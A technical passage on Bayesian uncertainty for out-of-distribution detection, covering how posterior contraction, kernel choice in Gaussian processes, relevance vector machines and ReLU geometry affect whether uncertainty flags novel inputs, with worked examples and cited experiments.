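A small experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They trained a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. They put a prior on the layer's weights and used a Laplace approximation to the posterior. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model with the most probable weights. The posterior covers only the last layer, so the experiment leaves out uncertainty about the features.

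The score was the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction, not mutual information. It depends on how confident each plausible model is and how much the models disagree. Once the models no longer disagree, the score must match a single model's score. The result also gives some support to the usual expectation, because if detection was better when the posterior was wide, disagreement between models was probably helping to find novel inputs.

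The two scores can disagree. For example, a two-class classifier might have a mean logit of 3 for a familiar input and 4 for a novel one, with both means staying fixed as the training data grow. With N training labels, the posterior variance of the logit is 16/N for the familiar input and 1,600/N for the novel one.

| | Familiar, N = 100 | Novel, N = 100 | Familiar, N = 10,000 | Novel, N = 10,000 |
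|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |

With 100 labels, maximum softmax probability and mutual information both identify the novel input. With 10,000, maximum softmax probability ranks the novel input as more familiar than the other input. Mutual information is still about 39 times higher for the novel input, but both values are close to zero. This drop would not change an AUROC computed from mutual information, but it would affect a deployed detector with a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.01 bits flags the novel input with 100 labels and neither input with 10,000.

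More data can also cause mutual information to rank a novel input below a familiar one. When the logit's variance s² is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)s², where p is the predicted probability, so a very confident prediction lowers it. If the novel input had a mean logit of 10 instead of 4, its mutual information would be higher than the familiar input's with 100 labels, but only about a tenth as large with 10,000.

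Regression has no such factor, and there the ranking can settle on something useful. For linear regression with an intercept and noise variance σ², the function variance with many labels is approximately

(σ²/N) × (1 + d(x)²)

where d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance of x from the training mean. The variance goes to zero everywhere, but its ranking of inputs approaches a ranking by distance from the data. The earlier example of a line through the origin, with training inputs centred on 10, had zero variance at input 0. Adding an intercept gives input 0 about 101 times the variance of input 10, however large N becomes. If x stands for a network's features, this ranking is still only as good as the features.

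Whether detection gets worse with more data depends on the score and on what the models predict at novel inputs, as well as on posterior contraction.

### Which uncertainty more data can remove

The premise that the posterior contracts to a point is also less general than it sounds. Given the weights, the label y at a new input x is independent of the training labels. For the exact posterior, it follows that

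I(y; w | x, D) = I(y; w | x) − I(y; D | x)

where the left side is an average over the datasets that the prior and the training inputs make probable. The first term on the right is the mutual information at x before any training. The second is how much the training labels reveal about the label at x. More training labels can only increase it, so on average the exact posterior's mutual information never rises with more data, at familiar and novel inputs alike. It falls to zero at x only if the training labels eventually reveal everything about y that the weights would. The argument from unlimited data assumes that this happens for every x, including inputs that the training distribution never produces.

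The assumption is reasonable for identifiable models, in which any two parameter settings predict different labels somewhere in the training region. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) states that epistemic uncertainty in these models contracts in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The paper adds that this guarantee fails for models with more parameters than the data can determine, which include most modern networks.

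Both situations can arise in a model with one or two parameters. Let the training inputs be spread evenly over [0, 1], with noise of variance 1. The first model is a line, f(x) = wx, with a standard normal prior on w. Its function variance at x is about x²/(1 + N/3), which goes to zero everywhere. The second model adds a bend at 1:

f(x) = wx + v max(0, x − 1)

v also has a standard normal prior, independent of w. The added term is zero on [0, 1], so the training labels carry no information about v, and its posterior stays equal to its prior. The table gives the standard deviation of the function.

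| Training labels | Line, x = 0.5 | Line, x = 5 | Line with a bend, x = 0.5 | Line with a bend, x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 4.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.0087 | 0.087 | 0.0087 | 4.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00087 | 0.0087 | 0.00087 | 4.00 |

Inference is exact in both models. For the line, the standard deviation at 5 is ten times that at 0.5, however much training data there is. For the line with a bend, the ratio rises from about 48 to about 4,600 as in-distribution data are added, so the novel input stands out more clearly, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues predict.

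The added term is a ReLU unit that is inactive on all the training data, so a neural network could contain one. When the data fit several settings of the weights, uncertainty remains outside the training region only if those settings give different functions there. Reordering the hidden units, for instance, changes the weights but not the function.

More data from the same problem would not reduce the variance at 5 in the model with a bend, and D'Angelo and Henning hesitated to call this kind of uncertainty epistemic for that reason. The choice of term affects how to read the argument from unlimited data. If "epistemic" covers only uncertainty that in-distribution data can remove, epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit by definition, but the mutual information that a practitioner computes from the posterior still includes the uncertainty that remains.

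How much uncertainty remains as the data grow depends on fine details of the prior. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (2009) studies when the posterior variance at a point goes to zero under noise-free observations. For a large class of kernels, this happens only if observations come arbitrarily close to the point. Vazquez and Bect called this the No-Empty-Ball property. *Properties and comparison of some Kriging sub-model aggregation methods* (2017) uses it to show that, at any fixed distance from the observations, the variance stays above some positive number however many observations there are.

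With the exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), some variance remains outside [0, 1] even if the function is known exactly on the whole interval. At a distance t above 1, the variance is 1 − exp(−2t), which is 0.18 at t = 0.1 and 0.86 at t = 1. The popular Gaussian (RBF) kernel behaves differently. Its functions are so smooth that their values on an interval determine them everywhere, so unlimited data on [0, 1] would in principle remove the variance even at x = 5. With any realistic amount of noisy data, however, the variance many length-scales away barely changes.

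None of this helps detection if "OOD" means rare under p(x) instead of impossible. If the earlier cat-and-dog classifier had ten million labelled photographs, about 100 would be infrared, and uncertainty about infrared animals would fall even under a prior that treats them as a separate problem, although they would be exactly as rare as before. The argument from unlimited data therefore holds up well for inputs that are rare but possible. For inputs outside the support, it shows that zero uncertainty does not imply familiarity, but not that the uncertainty there must vanish.

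### Small datasets, large networks and the uncertainty hole

In experiments, the measured uncertainty of trained networks doesn't always fall with more data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, set out three expectations: epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, rise with the number of parameters, and be higher on OOD inputs. They measured mutual information with ensembles and with dropout, so their results describe approximations of the posterior, not the exact posterior.

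An initial experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 training images, mutual information on test images fell with more data, as expected, but below that it rose with more data. With large training sets, uncertainty was also clearly higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, but this difference disappeared with small sets.

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied network size and training-set size together, using networks with two hidden layers. One version was an ensemble of ten networks, and the other was a single network with half its hidden units dropped at random in each of 30 passes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, uncertainty fell with more data but also with larger networks. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected a peak. This low region is the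 "hole". Accuracy did not drop in the larger networks, so poor classification does not explain the low uncertainty.

The fall in uncertainty as networks grow doesn't contradict Bayes' rule, because a larger network with its own prior is a different model, and its extra weights don't necessarily make its functions more varied. The rise in uncertainty with more data is harder to attribute to an exact posterior. The identity above rules out such a rise on average, though a real dataset may differ from the ones the prior makes probable. Training may explain part of the rise. In the experiments that varied both network and dataset size, Fellaji and Pennerath fixed the number of passes through the data, so at a given batch size, networks trained on less data also had fewer weight updates.

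*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests a reason for the collapse in large networks. If each member of an ensemble is itself an average over many models, the disagreement between members goes to zero as those averages grow. Averaging 100 independent models, for example, divides the variance by 100. The paper demonstrates the effect with ensembles of random forests, which disagree less as trees are added to each forest. If a large network behaves like an average over many smaller ones, ten large networks could agree for the same reason, even while a posterior over the smaller networks remained wide.

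Fellaji and Pennerath tested detection with photographs of house numbers as the novel inputs for CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing for MNIST. On MNIST, the novel inputs had higher average uncertainty at every combination of sizes. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in two regions. One was the hole, and the other contained small networks trained on many images, whose uncertainty was low on CIFAR-10 and even lower on the house numbers. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the second failure. It resembles the decline that Li and colleagues predict, but large networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well, so plentiful data does not by itself prevent detection.

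A related pattern appears when researchers measure error instead of disagreement. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compares classifiers with an oracle that supplies the true label probabilities, and defines epistemic error as the divergence between the two. On small ImageNet pictures, this error was low for very small training sets, rose between about 2,000 and 10,000 images, and then fell as a power of the dataset size. The paper attributes the low initial error to overfitting and overconfidence. This error can be large even when all models agree, so its decline doesn't show that a posterior was contracting.

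*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) gives the most direct measurements of how detection by mutual information changes with the amount of training data. Raina and Schmah trained a Bayesian version of LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, holding back a fifth of each set for validation, and scored test inputs using 500 samples of the weights. The unfamiliar inputs were clothing (FashionMNIST), characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), cursive Japanese characters (KuzushijiMNIST) and letters in various fonts (notMNIST).

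| AUROC of mutual information | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.938 |
| Omniglot | 0.939 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| KuzushijiMNIST | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.951 |
| notMNIST | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.929 |

Detection improved on all four datasets at each step, but less steadily at a single threshold. When the threshold caught 95% of the clothing pictures, it also flagged 50% of the digits after training on 500, 58% after 1,000 and 21% after 5,000.

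These figures count against a general rule that more data makes epistemic uncertainty a worse detector, at least up to 5,000 images. They don't isolate the posterior's contribution, because the classifier's accuracy also rose, from 92.6% to 97.9%. An ordinary LeNet-5 scored by the entropy of its softmax output also got better at detecting the clothing pictures, improving from 0.524 to 0.793.

The posterior was also a rough approximation. Raina and Schmah used variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, which ignores correlations between weights. They also multiplied the term that keeps the approximation close to the prior by 0.1. If the likelihood kept its usual scale, this amounts to counting every label ten times, so the approximation targets a narrower distribution than the true posterior.

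In the same paper, mutual information did badly in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, used its weights to set the prior, and trained on 5,000 images. Mutual information averaged an AUROC of 0.687 across four unfamiliar datasets, with only 0.564 on Textures. Predictive entropy, computed from the same weight samples, averaged 0.912. They attribute the difference to the simple Gaussian prior. The result shows that an epistemic measure can perform much worse than one that also includes aleatoric uncertainty, but they tried only one training-set size, so it doesn't show what more data would do.

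On larger tasks in vision and language, Rosso and colleagues found that uncertainty from popular Bayesian and ensemble methods follows scaling laws in dataset and model size, both in and out of distribution. They conclude that typical datasets are too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. If so, the limit in which all disagreement vanishes does not describe most trained networks well. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) argues that such measurements capture only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, since these methods usually keep the architecture fixed and vary only the weights. It predicts that the visible fraction grows with model size. This is compatible with less disagreement in larger networks, because total epistemic uncertainty can shrink at the same time.

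## When posterior variance does follow distance from the data

In Gaussian process regression, the posterior variance at any input has a short, exact formula, so we can work out when and why it rises with distance from the data. It does rise with the RBF kernel, and D'Angelo and Henning use this case to illustrate what using uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs would require. Small changes to the kernel remove the effect or reverse it.

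### The formula for the variance

Let the prior on f be a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k, and let each label be yᵢ = f(xᵢ) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Suppose first that there is only one label, y₁. Under the prior, f(x) and y₁ are jointly Gaussian. The variance of f(x) is k(x, x), the variance of y₁ is k(x₁, x₁) + σ², and their covariance is k(x, x₁).

Now subtract from f(x) the multiple of y₁ that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with y₁. That multiple is

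c = k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero correlation means independence, so observing y₁ provides no information about the remainder f(x) − c y₁. Once y₁ is known, c y₁ is just a number. All the uncertainty left in f(x) is therefore the variance of the remainder:

Var(f(x) | y₁) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

With n labels, the same argument gives

Var(f(x) | D) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

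Here kₓ lists the prior covariances between f(x) and the function's values at the training inputs, K holds the covariances among those values, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance at x. The second term, which is never negative, is the amount by which the labels reduce that variance.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006) point out in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that this variance depends on the training inputs but not on the labels. Changing a label from 0 to 50 leaves the variance the same everywhere, however badly the model fits the new label. Labels do affect the variance indirectly if the modeller uses them to tune the kernel or the noise level. Extra training data can also never raise the variance at any input. The earlier identity for mutual information guaranteed this only on average over datasets, but for Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise it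 holds for every dataset. Rasmussen and Williams caution that this stronger guarantee does not hold for Bayesian models in general.

Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the posterior variance depends only on where the labelled inputs are. This makes it a plausible measure of novelty, but the kernel determines how those positions affect it.

### One label under four kernels

The RBF kernel is

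k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the function's value can change much. Take ℓ = 1, a single training input at 0 and noise variance 0.01. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the squared covariance with the training input is exp(−x²), so the posterior variance is

1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

The posterior variance is about 0.01 at x = 0, 0.64 at x = 1 and 1.00 at x = 3. The label at x = 0 has almost no effect at x = 3, so the variance there is almost exactly its prior value. That uncertainty comes from the prior the modeller chose and was not learned from the data.

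Posterior variance follows distance from the data when the prior variance is the same at every input and the covariance between two function values falls towards zero as their inputs move apart.

The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ breaks both conditions. It gives the lines through the origin of the earlier one-parameter regression. With a training input at 1 and the same noise, the posterior variance is

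x² − x² / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099x²

As before, this is zero at x = 0, where the model has no label.

The constant kernel k(x, x′) = 1 violates only the condition on covariance. Its functions are all constant, so a label at x = 0 reduces the variance to 0.0099 at every input, including x = 1,000,000. A periodic kernel has the same problem at inputs a whole number of periods from the data.

To break only the condition on prior variance, let every function be a multiple of one bump centred on 0:

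k(x, x′) = exp(−x²/2) exp(−x′²/2)

The kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x² + x′²)/2) has the same covariance with a training input at 0 as the RBF kernel, exp(−x²/2), but its prior variance is exp(−x²) instead of 1. With that single training input and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance is about 0.0099 exp(−x²), which is highest at the training input and shrinks with distance from it.

| Kernel | Training input | Variance at 0 | Variance at 1 | Variance at 3 |
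|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.089 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Single bump | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 | 0.0000012 |

Inference is exact in every row. The RBF and single-bump models have the same training input and the same covariance with it, yet their posterior variances at input 3 differ by a factor of almost a million.

### The relevance vector machine

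The single bump is a small version of a model that people used in practice, the relevance vector machine, which Tipping introduced in 2001. It predicts with a weighted sum of basis functions, usually one bump centred on each training input. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with its own variance, and training adjusts these variances to maximise the probability of the observed labels. Many of the variances go to zero, which removes the corresponding bumps. The remaining bumps are called relevance vectors, and because there are few of them, the model needs little computation to make predictions.

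Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, showed that this model becomes more certain as inputs move away from its training data. If weight j has prior variance sⱼ and basis function φⱼ, the prior variance of the function at x is

Σⱼ sⱼ φⱼ(x)²

Far from all the bumps, every φⱼ(x) is close to zero, so the prior has almost no variance there. The prior in effect makes the function flat wherever there are no training inputs. The function's variance is largest near the relevance vectors and disappears far from them, where only label noise contributes to the predictive variance.

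Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela also tried basis functions of the form log(1 + |x − xⱼ|²), which grow without limit, but the uncertainty still did not increase with distance from the data. They attribute this to the small number of basis functions. A model with M basis functions has only M adjustable weights, so labels that determine those weights determine the function everywhere.

Their remedy was to add one more bump at prediction time, centred on the test input. They gave its weight a prior variance equal to the variance of the training labels, which amounts to assuming that the function may vary anywhere. Adding the bump can never reduce the predictive variance. They tested the change on Boston house prices, with 13 input variables, and on data from a robot arm, with eight. They scored each model by the average negative log density it assigned to the test labels, where lower is better.

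| Negative log density of test labels | House prices | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance vector machine | 0.469 | −1.216 |
| With the added bump | 0.408 | −1.330 |
| Gaussian process with RBF kernel | 0.219 | −1.745 |

The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so these figures show better ordinary predictions, not better detection of novel inputs. The Gaussian process also had lower average errors, so not all of its advantage came from better uncertainty estimates. Another drawback is that with the added bump, the model needs the whole training set for each prediction. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela offered the bump as support for their analysis and did not recommend it for practical use.

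They also show that the relevance vector machine becomes the favourable case, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, if its bumps are spread evenly over the whole input space and their number grows without limit while the prior variance of each weight shrinks to match. No input is then far from a bump, so the prior variance is the same everywhere.

### How far the comparison with density estimation holds

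A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel has low variance near its training inputs and high variance elsewhere, even though it contains no model of p(x). D'Angelo and Henning explain this by rewriting the variance as

Var(f(x) | D) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the weights β(x) are the entries of (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate p(x) by placing a bump on each training input and averaging the bumps. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the variance, loosely, as a constant minus p(x). They had made the same comparison in a shorter paper, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*. In both papers, the comparison depends on a constant prior variance and a covariance related to distance, and they did not find these properties in the kernel of a wide ReLU network.

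With one training input, the subtracted term in the example above, exp(−x²)/1.01, is exactly proportional to a density estimate that uses a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√2. The proportionality is nearly exact for several training inputs many length scales apart.

With an RBF kernel, uncertainty can follow the shape of two-dimensional data even when that shape has holes. D'Angelo and Henning drew 50 training inputs from two concentric rings and treated both the centre and the gap between the rings as out-of-distribution. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both places. A detector based on distance from the training mean would have failed at the centre, because the mean of the rings is there.

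The comparison weakens when training inputs are close enough to affect one another. D'Angelo and Henning's appendix takes the weights βᵢ(x) to be non-negative, as the weights in a density estimate are. This is false in general. Take an RBF kernel with ℓ = 1, noiseless labels at 0 and 1, and a test input at 2. The weights satisfy

β₀ + 0.607β₁ = 0.135

0.607β₀ + β₁ = 0.607

The solution is β₀ ≈ −0.37 and β₁ ≈ 0.83. The model's prediction at 2 uses the same weights, so it is −0.37 times the label at 0 plus 0.83 times the label at 1. β₀ is negative because, for a smooth function, a low value at 0 followed by a higher value at 1 suggests an upward trend. Rasmussen and Williams plot such weights for 50 training inputs and find that they oscillate and become negative on either side of the test input. The negative parts shrink when the labels are noisier. In the two-label example, β₀ stays negative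 until the noise variance exceeds 1.72, well above the prior variance of 1.

The label at 0 lowers the variance at 2 even though its weight is negative. With only the label at 1, the variance at 2 is 0.63, and adding the label at 0 lowers it to 0.55. The term for input 0 adds 0.05 to the variance, but the label also raises β₁ from 0.61 to 0.83, which lowers the variance by more than 0.05. It is still true that labels never increase the variance and that distant ones barely affect it. But the terms of the sum are not separate contributions from each training input, as they would be in a density estimate.

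D'Angelo and Henning also appeal to the limit of infinite data and zero length scale, where a density estimate becomes exact. They suggest that the variance is then approximately 1 − p(x). This cannot hold literally, since a density can exceed 1. A uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.5 has density 2, which would make the variance −1. The density estimate also becomes exact only if the number of training inputs under each bump grows without limit. With noisy labels, that many neighbours drive the posterior variance towards zero throughout the training region. The variance would then separate places with data from places without any, but 1 minus the variance would no longer show where in the training region inputs are common and where they are rare.

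### Density and coverage

An older paper, *On the relationship between Bayesian error bars and the input data density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995), better explains what happens where data are plentiful. It covers models that predict with a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. Bishop, a co-author, had earlier conjectured a link between error bars and density.

The simplest of their models divides the input space into separate bins and estimates one constant in each. If the prior is weak, the estimate in a bin is essentially the average of its nᵢ noisy labels, so its variance is σ²/nᵢ. A bin of volume V, in a region of density p(x), contains about N p(x) V of the N training inputs. The variance is therefore inversely proportional to density. For overlapping basis functions, Williams and colleagues derived the approximation

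Var(f(x) | D) ≈ σ² / (N p(x) V(x))

where V(x) is the volume of the region around x whose labels have a substantial influence on the prediction. They checked this on inputs from a mixture of two one-dimensional normal distributions. Three models with 16 basis functions each, trained on 1,000 points, followed the relationship closely where data were dense. So did a small neural network with two hidden units, trained on 200 points.

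The relationship holds in dense regions, but detecting novel inputs requires it to hold in sparse ones. Williams and colleagues found that in sparse regions the model drew on labels from a much wider area, over which the density changed, so they expected the approximation to fail there. In dense regions, the function variance is tiny compared with the label noise.

Posterior variance can fail to track data density when labels are spread unevenly across inputs. Suppose a Gaussian process with length scale ℓ = 1 and noise variance 0.01 has 1,000 labels at input 0 and one at input 10. The density column gives a kernel density estimate that uses the same kernel, scaled to equal 1 at input 10.

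| Input | Estimated density | Function variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 882 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The inverse relationship between variance and density holds well when comparing the inputs 0 and 10. But 0.5 has 882 times the estimated density of 10 and also about 22 times its variance. Repeating a measurement at 0 makes the estimate of f(0) very precise, but it cannot determine how much the function changes between 0 and 0.5. A single label at 10 determines f(10) fairly well. The variance measures how well nearby labels cover an input, which is different from how common that input is. Real training inputs rarely concentrate on one point, so the mismatch between density and variance will usually be smaller.

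Williams and colleagues proved that, in their models, a single training input is enough to pull the function variance at that input below the noise variance, and they saw this as a risk. The width of the dip in variance around the input depends on the prior covariance. If most of the data lie in one region, that region largely determines the estimated noise level. When this estimate is low, the model will also be highly confident around an isolated training input elsewhere, based on one label. They suggested letting the noise level vary with the input, since one label provides little evidence that the noise near it is small.

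With an RBF kernel, a single infrared picture of a cat among the daytime photographs would lower the variance for other infrared pictures close to it.

### From two dimensions to images

D'Angelo and Henning also tested exact Gaussian process regression on images from SplitMNIST, which divides MNIST's handwritten digits into five two-digit tasks, such as telling 0 from 1. Exact inference isn't possible for Gaussian process classification, so they treated each task as regression with labels −1 and 1. They trained on only 1,000 images per task to limit computation. The OOD score was the standard deviation of the function at each test image. They used two sets of OOD images: the eight digits absent from the task, and clothing from FashionMNIST.

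The table gives their results averaged over the five tasks. The last five kernels are those of infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and different types of unit.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
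| Error function | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Cosine, weight variance 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, weight variance 10 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The RBF kernel was among the most accurate but had no clear advantage in detection. On the other digits, the kernels differed by at most 0.046 in AUROC, while the standard deviation across tasks was about 0.06 for most of them. On clothing, the ReLU and error-function kernels did slightly better than all the RBF kernels. The ReLU kernel has neither a constant prior variance nor a covariance that depends on distance alone, so a kernel can achieve a high AUROC on a particular benchmark without meeting these conditions.

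The length scale made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to the detection of clothing. Modellers often choose it by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the observed labels before seeing them. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate the choice with data generated at ℓ = 1. A model with ℓ = 0.3 treated almost all the variation in the labels as signal, and its error bars grew quickly away from the data. A model with ℓ = 3 treated much of the variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at ℓ = 1 than at either of these values. It measures how well a length scale explains the training labels, so the length scale that maximises it need not be the best one for detecting clothing.

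D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the RBF kernel loses its advantage on images. With a short length scale, 1,000 images are far too few to cover a space of 784 pixel values, so a new handwritten digit can fall outside every region of low variance. A longer length scale extends those regions, but they then include out-of-distribution images, because the kernel measures distance pixel by pixel.

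A simplified digit shows how badly pixel distance can work. Let the only training image be a "1" drawn as a vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with white pixels equal to 1 on a background of 0. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, which puts the new image at a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Erasing the line altogether changes only 20 pixels, so a blank image is at a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5. With noise variance 0.01, the function variances are:

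| Length scale | Line moved by one pixel | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The posterior variance is lower for the blank image than for the shifted "1", and with a single training image this is true at every length scale. Real digits have thicker strokes, and a real training set contains digits in many positions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. D'Angelo and Henning found that some OOD images were closer to the training images than some of the test digits were, and that no length scale gave low variance for all the test digits and high variance for all the OOD images.

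They suggest that an RBF kernel based on a better measure of similarity between images might overcome these problems. Such a measure would have to treat a shifted "1" as close to the original and a blank image as far from it. By choosing the measure, the designer would decide which differences between images count as novelty, much as they do when choosing features for the Mahalanobis distance.

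## Why ReLU networks stay confident far from the data, and how far a Bayesian treatment corrects this

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel returns to its prior variance a few length scales from the data. By contrast, as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction, a single trained ReLU network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a broad family of classifiers. A distribution over the weights keeps the limiting confidence below 1, though sometimes only slightly.

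### Straight lines in every direction

When the set of active ReLU units is fixed and the rest output zero, the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so its output is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). This function changes only when a unit switches on or off. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, with one affine function in each. Each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

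A straight line outwards from the origin can't leave a convex region and re-enter it, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, each class's logit changes at a constant rate along the line.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows this. Let the logit for class 1 against class 2 be

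f(x) = −1 + 2 max(0, x) − 1.5 max(0, x − 2)

Both units are on when x > 2, and the logit is f(x) = 2 + 0.5x. At x = 10 the logit is 7, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.999. At x = 100 it is 52, and the probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻²³. Both units are off when x < 0, so the logit stays at −1 and the confidence at 0.73, however far x is from zero.

In each linear region, the logits of a ReLU network with K classes are Vx + a, where row vₖ of the matrix V holds the slopes of class k. Hein and colleagues prove that if no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as the scaling factor α grows.

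The proof takes the last region on the line through x and picks the class k with the largest slope vₖ·x in that direction. The probability of class k is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vⱼ − vₖ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ))

with the sum running over the other classes j. Each (vⱼ − vₖ)·x is negative, so every exponential goes to zero as α grows. The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, as they can along a decision boundary.

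The left side of the two-unit example violates the assumption because both classes have a slope of zero there, which makes their rows identical. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. If one region did have them, the theorem would fail to cover only the inputs in that region.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften a classifier's confidence, doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data. With a divisor of 10, the gap between the logits has to be ten times as large to give the same confidence, but a distant enough input still produces a gap that large.

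Classifiers built from bumps behave differently. Let the logits be

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ αₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

with one bump on each training input xᵢ. Far from all the training inputs every logit is close to zero, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. All K probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

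(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' bump weights. For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough.

That result does not involve a posterior. A Bayesian version with the same bumps would have almost no epistemic uncertainty far from the data, because every setting of the weights gives logits near zero there and all the models agree on 1/K. Predictive entropy would flag the distant input, but mutual information would be almost zero, as in the earlier case of two undecided models.

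### Scaled noise

Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up images of uniform random noise before a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. In each of 10,000 trials they found the smallest sufficient factor that was at least 1, and they reported the median. In a related test they clipped the scaled images to the valid range of pixel values, 0 to 1, and counted how many still got a confidence above 95%.

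They repeated both tests on networks trained with an objective that penalises confident predictions on noise images. The objective also penalises confident predictions on altered versions of these images, found by searching for the changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that make the network most confident.

| Trained on | Median factor, standard | Median factor, modified | Confident after clipping, standard | Confident after clipping, modified |
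|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The standard networks became almost certain at modest factors. The modified objective usually pushed the point of near-certainty further out, and enormously further on MNIST, but it couldn't remove that point because these are still ReLU networks and the theorem still applies to them.

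The clipped images matter more in practice because they are valid images. Multiplying uniform noise by 8 and clipping it sets about seven in eight pixel values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with darker specks. Standard networks were confident about nearly all such pictures, so bounding the inputs doesn't prevent the problem by itself. Hein and colleagues also altered unscaled noise images, by at most 0.3 per pixel, to make standard networks label them confidently. The average confidence on the altered images rounded to 100% for all four datasets.

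### Averaging over Gaussian weights

All of this concerns a single setting of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) instead considers a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with mean μ, usually the trained weights, and covariance Σ. Its theorems cover binary classification and rely on two approximations.

The first is to treat the logit as a linear function of the weights near μ:

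f(x; w) ≈ f(x; μ) + gᵀ(w − μ)

Here g holds the derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights, as in Bishop's formula for error bars. The logit then has a normal distribution with mean m = f(x; μ) and variance v = gᵀΣg. The second is the probit approximation, which replaces the average probability over that distribution with

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

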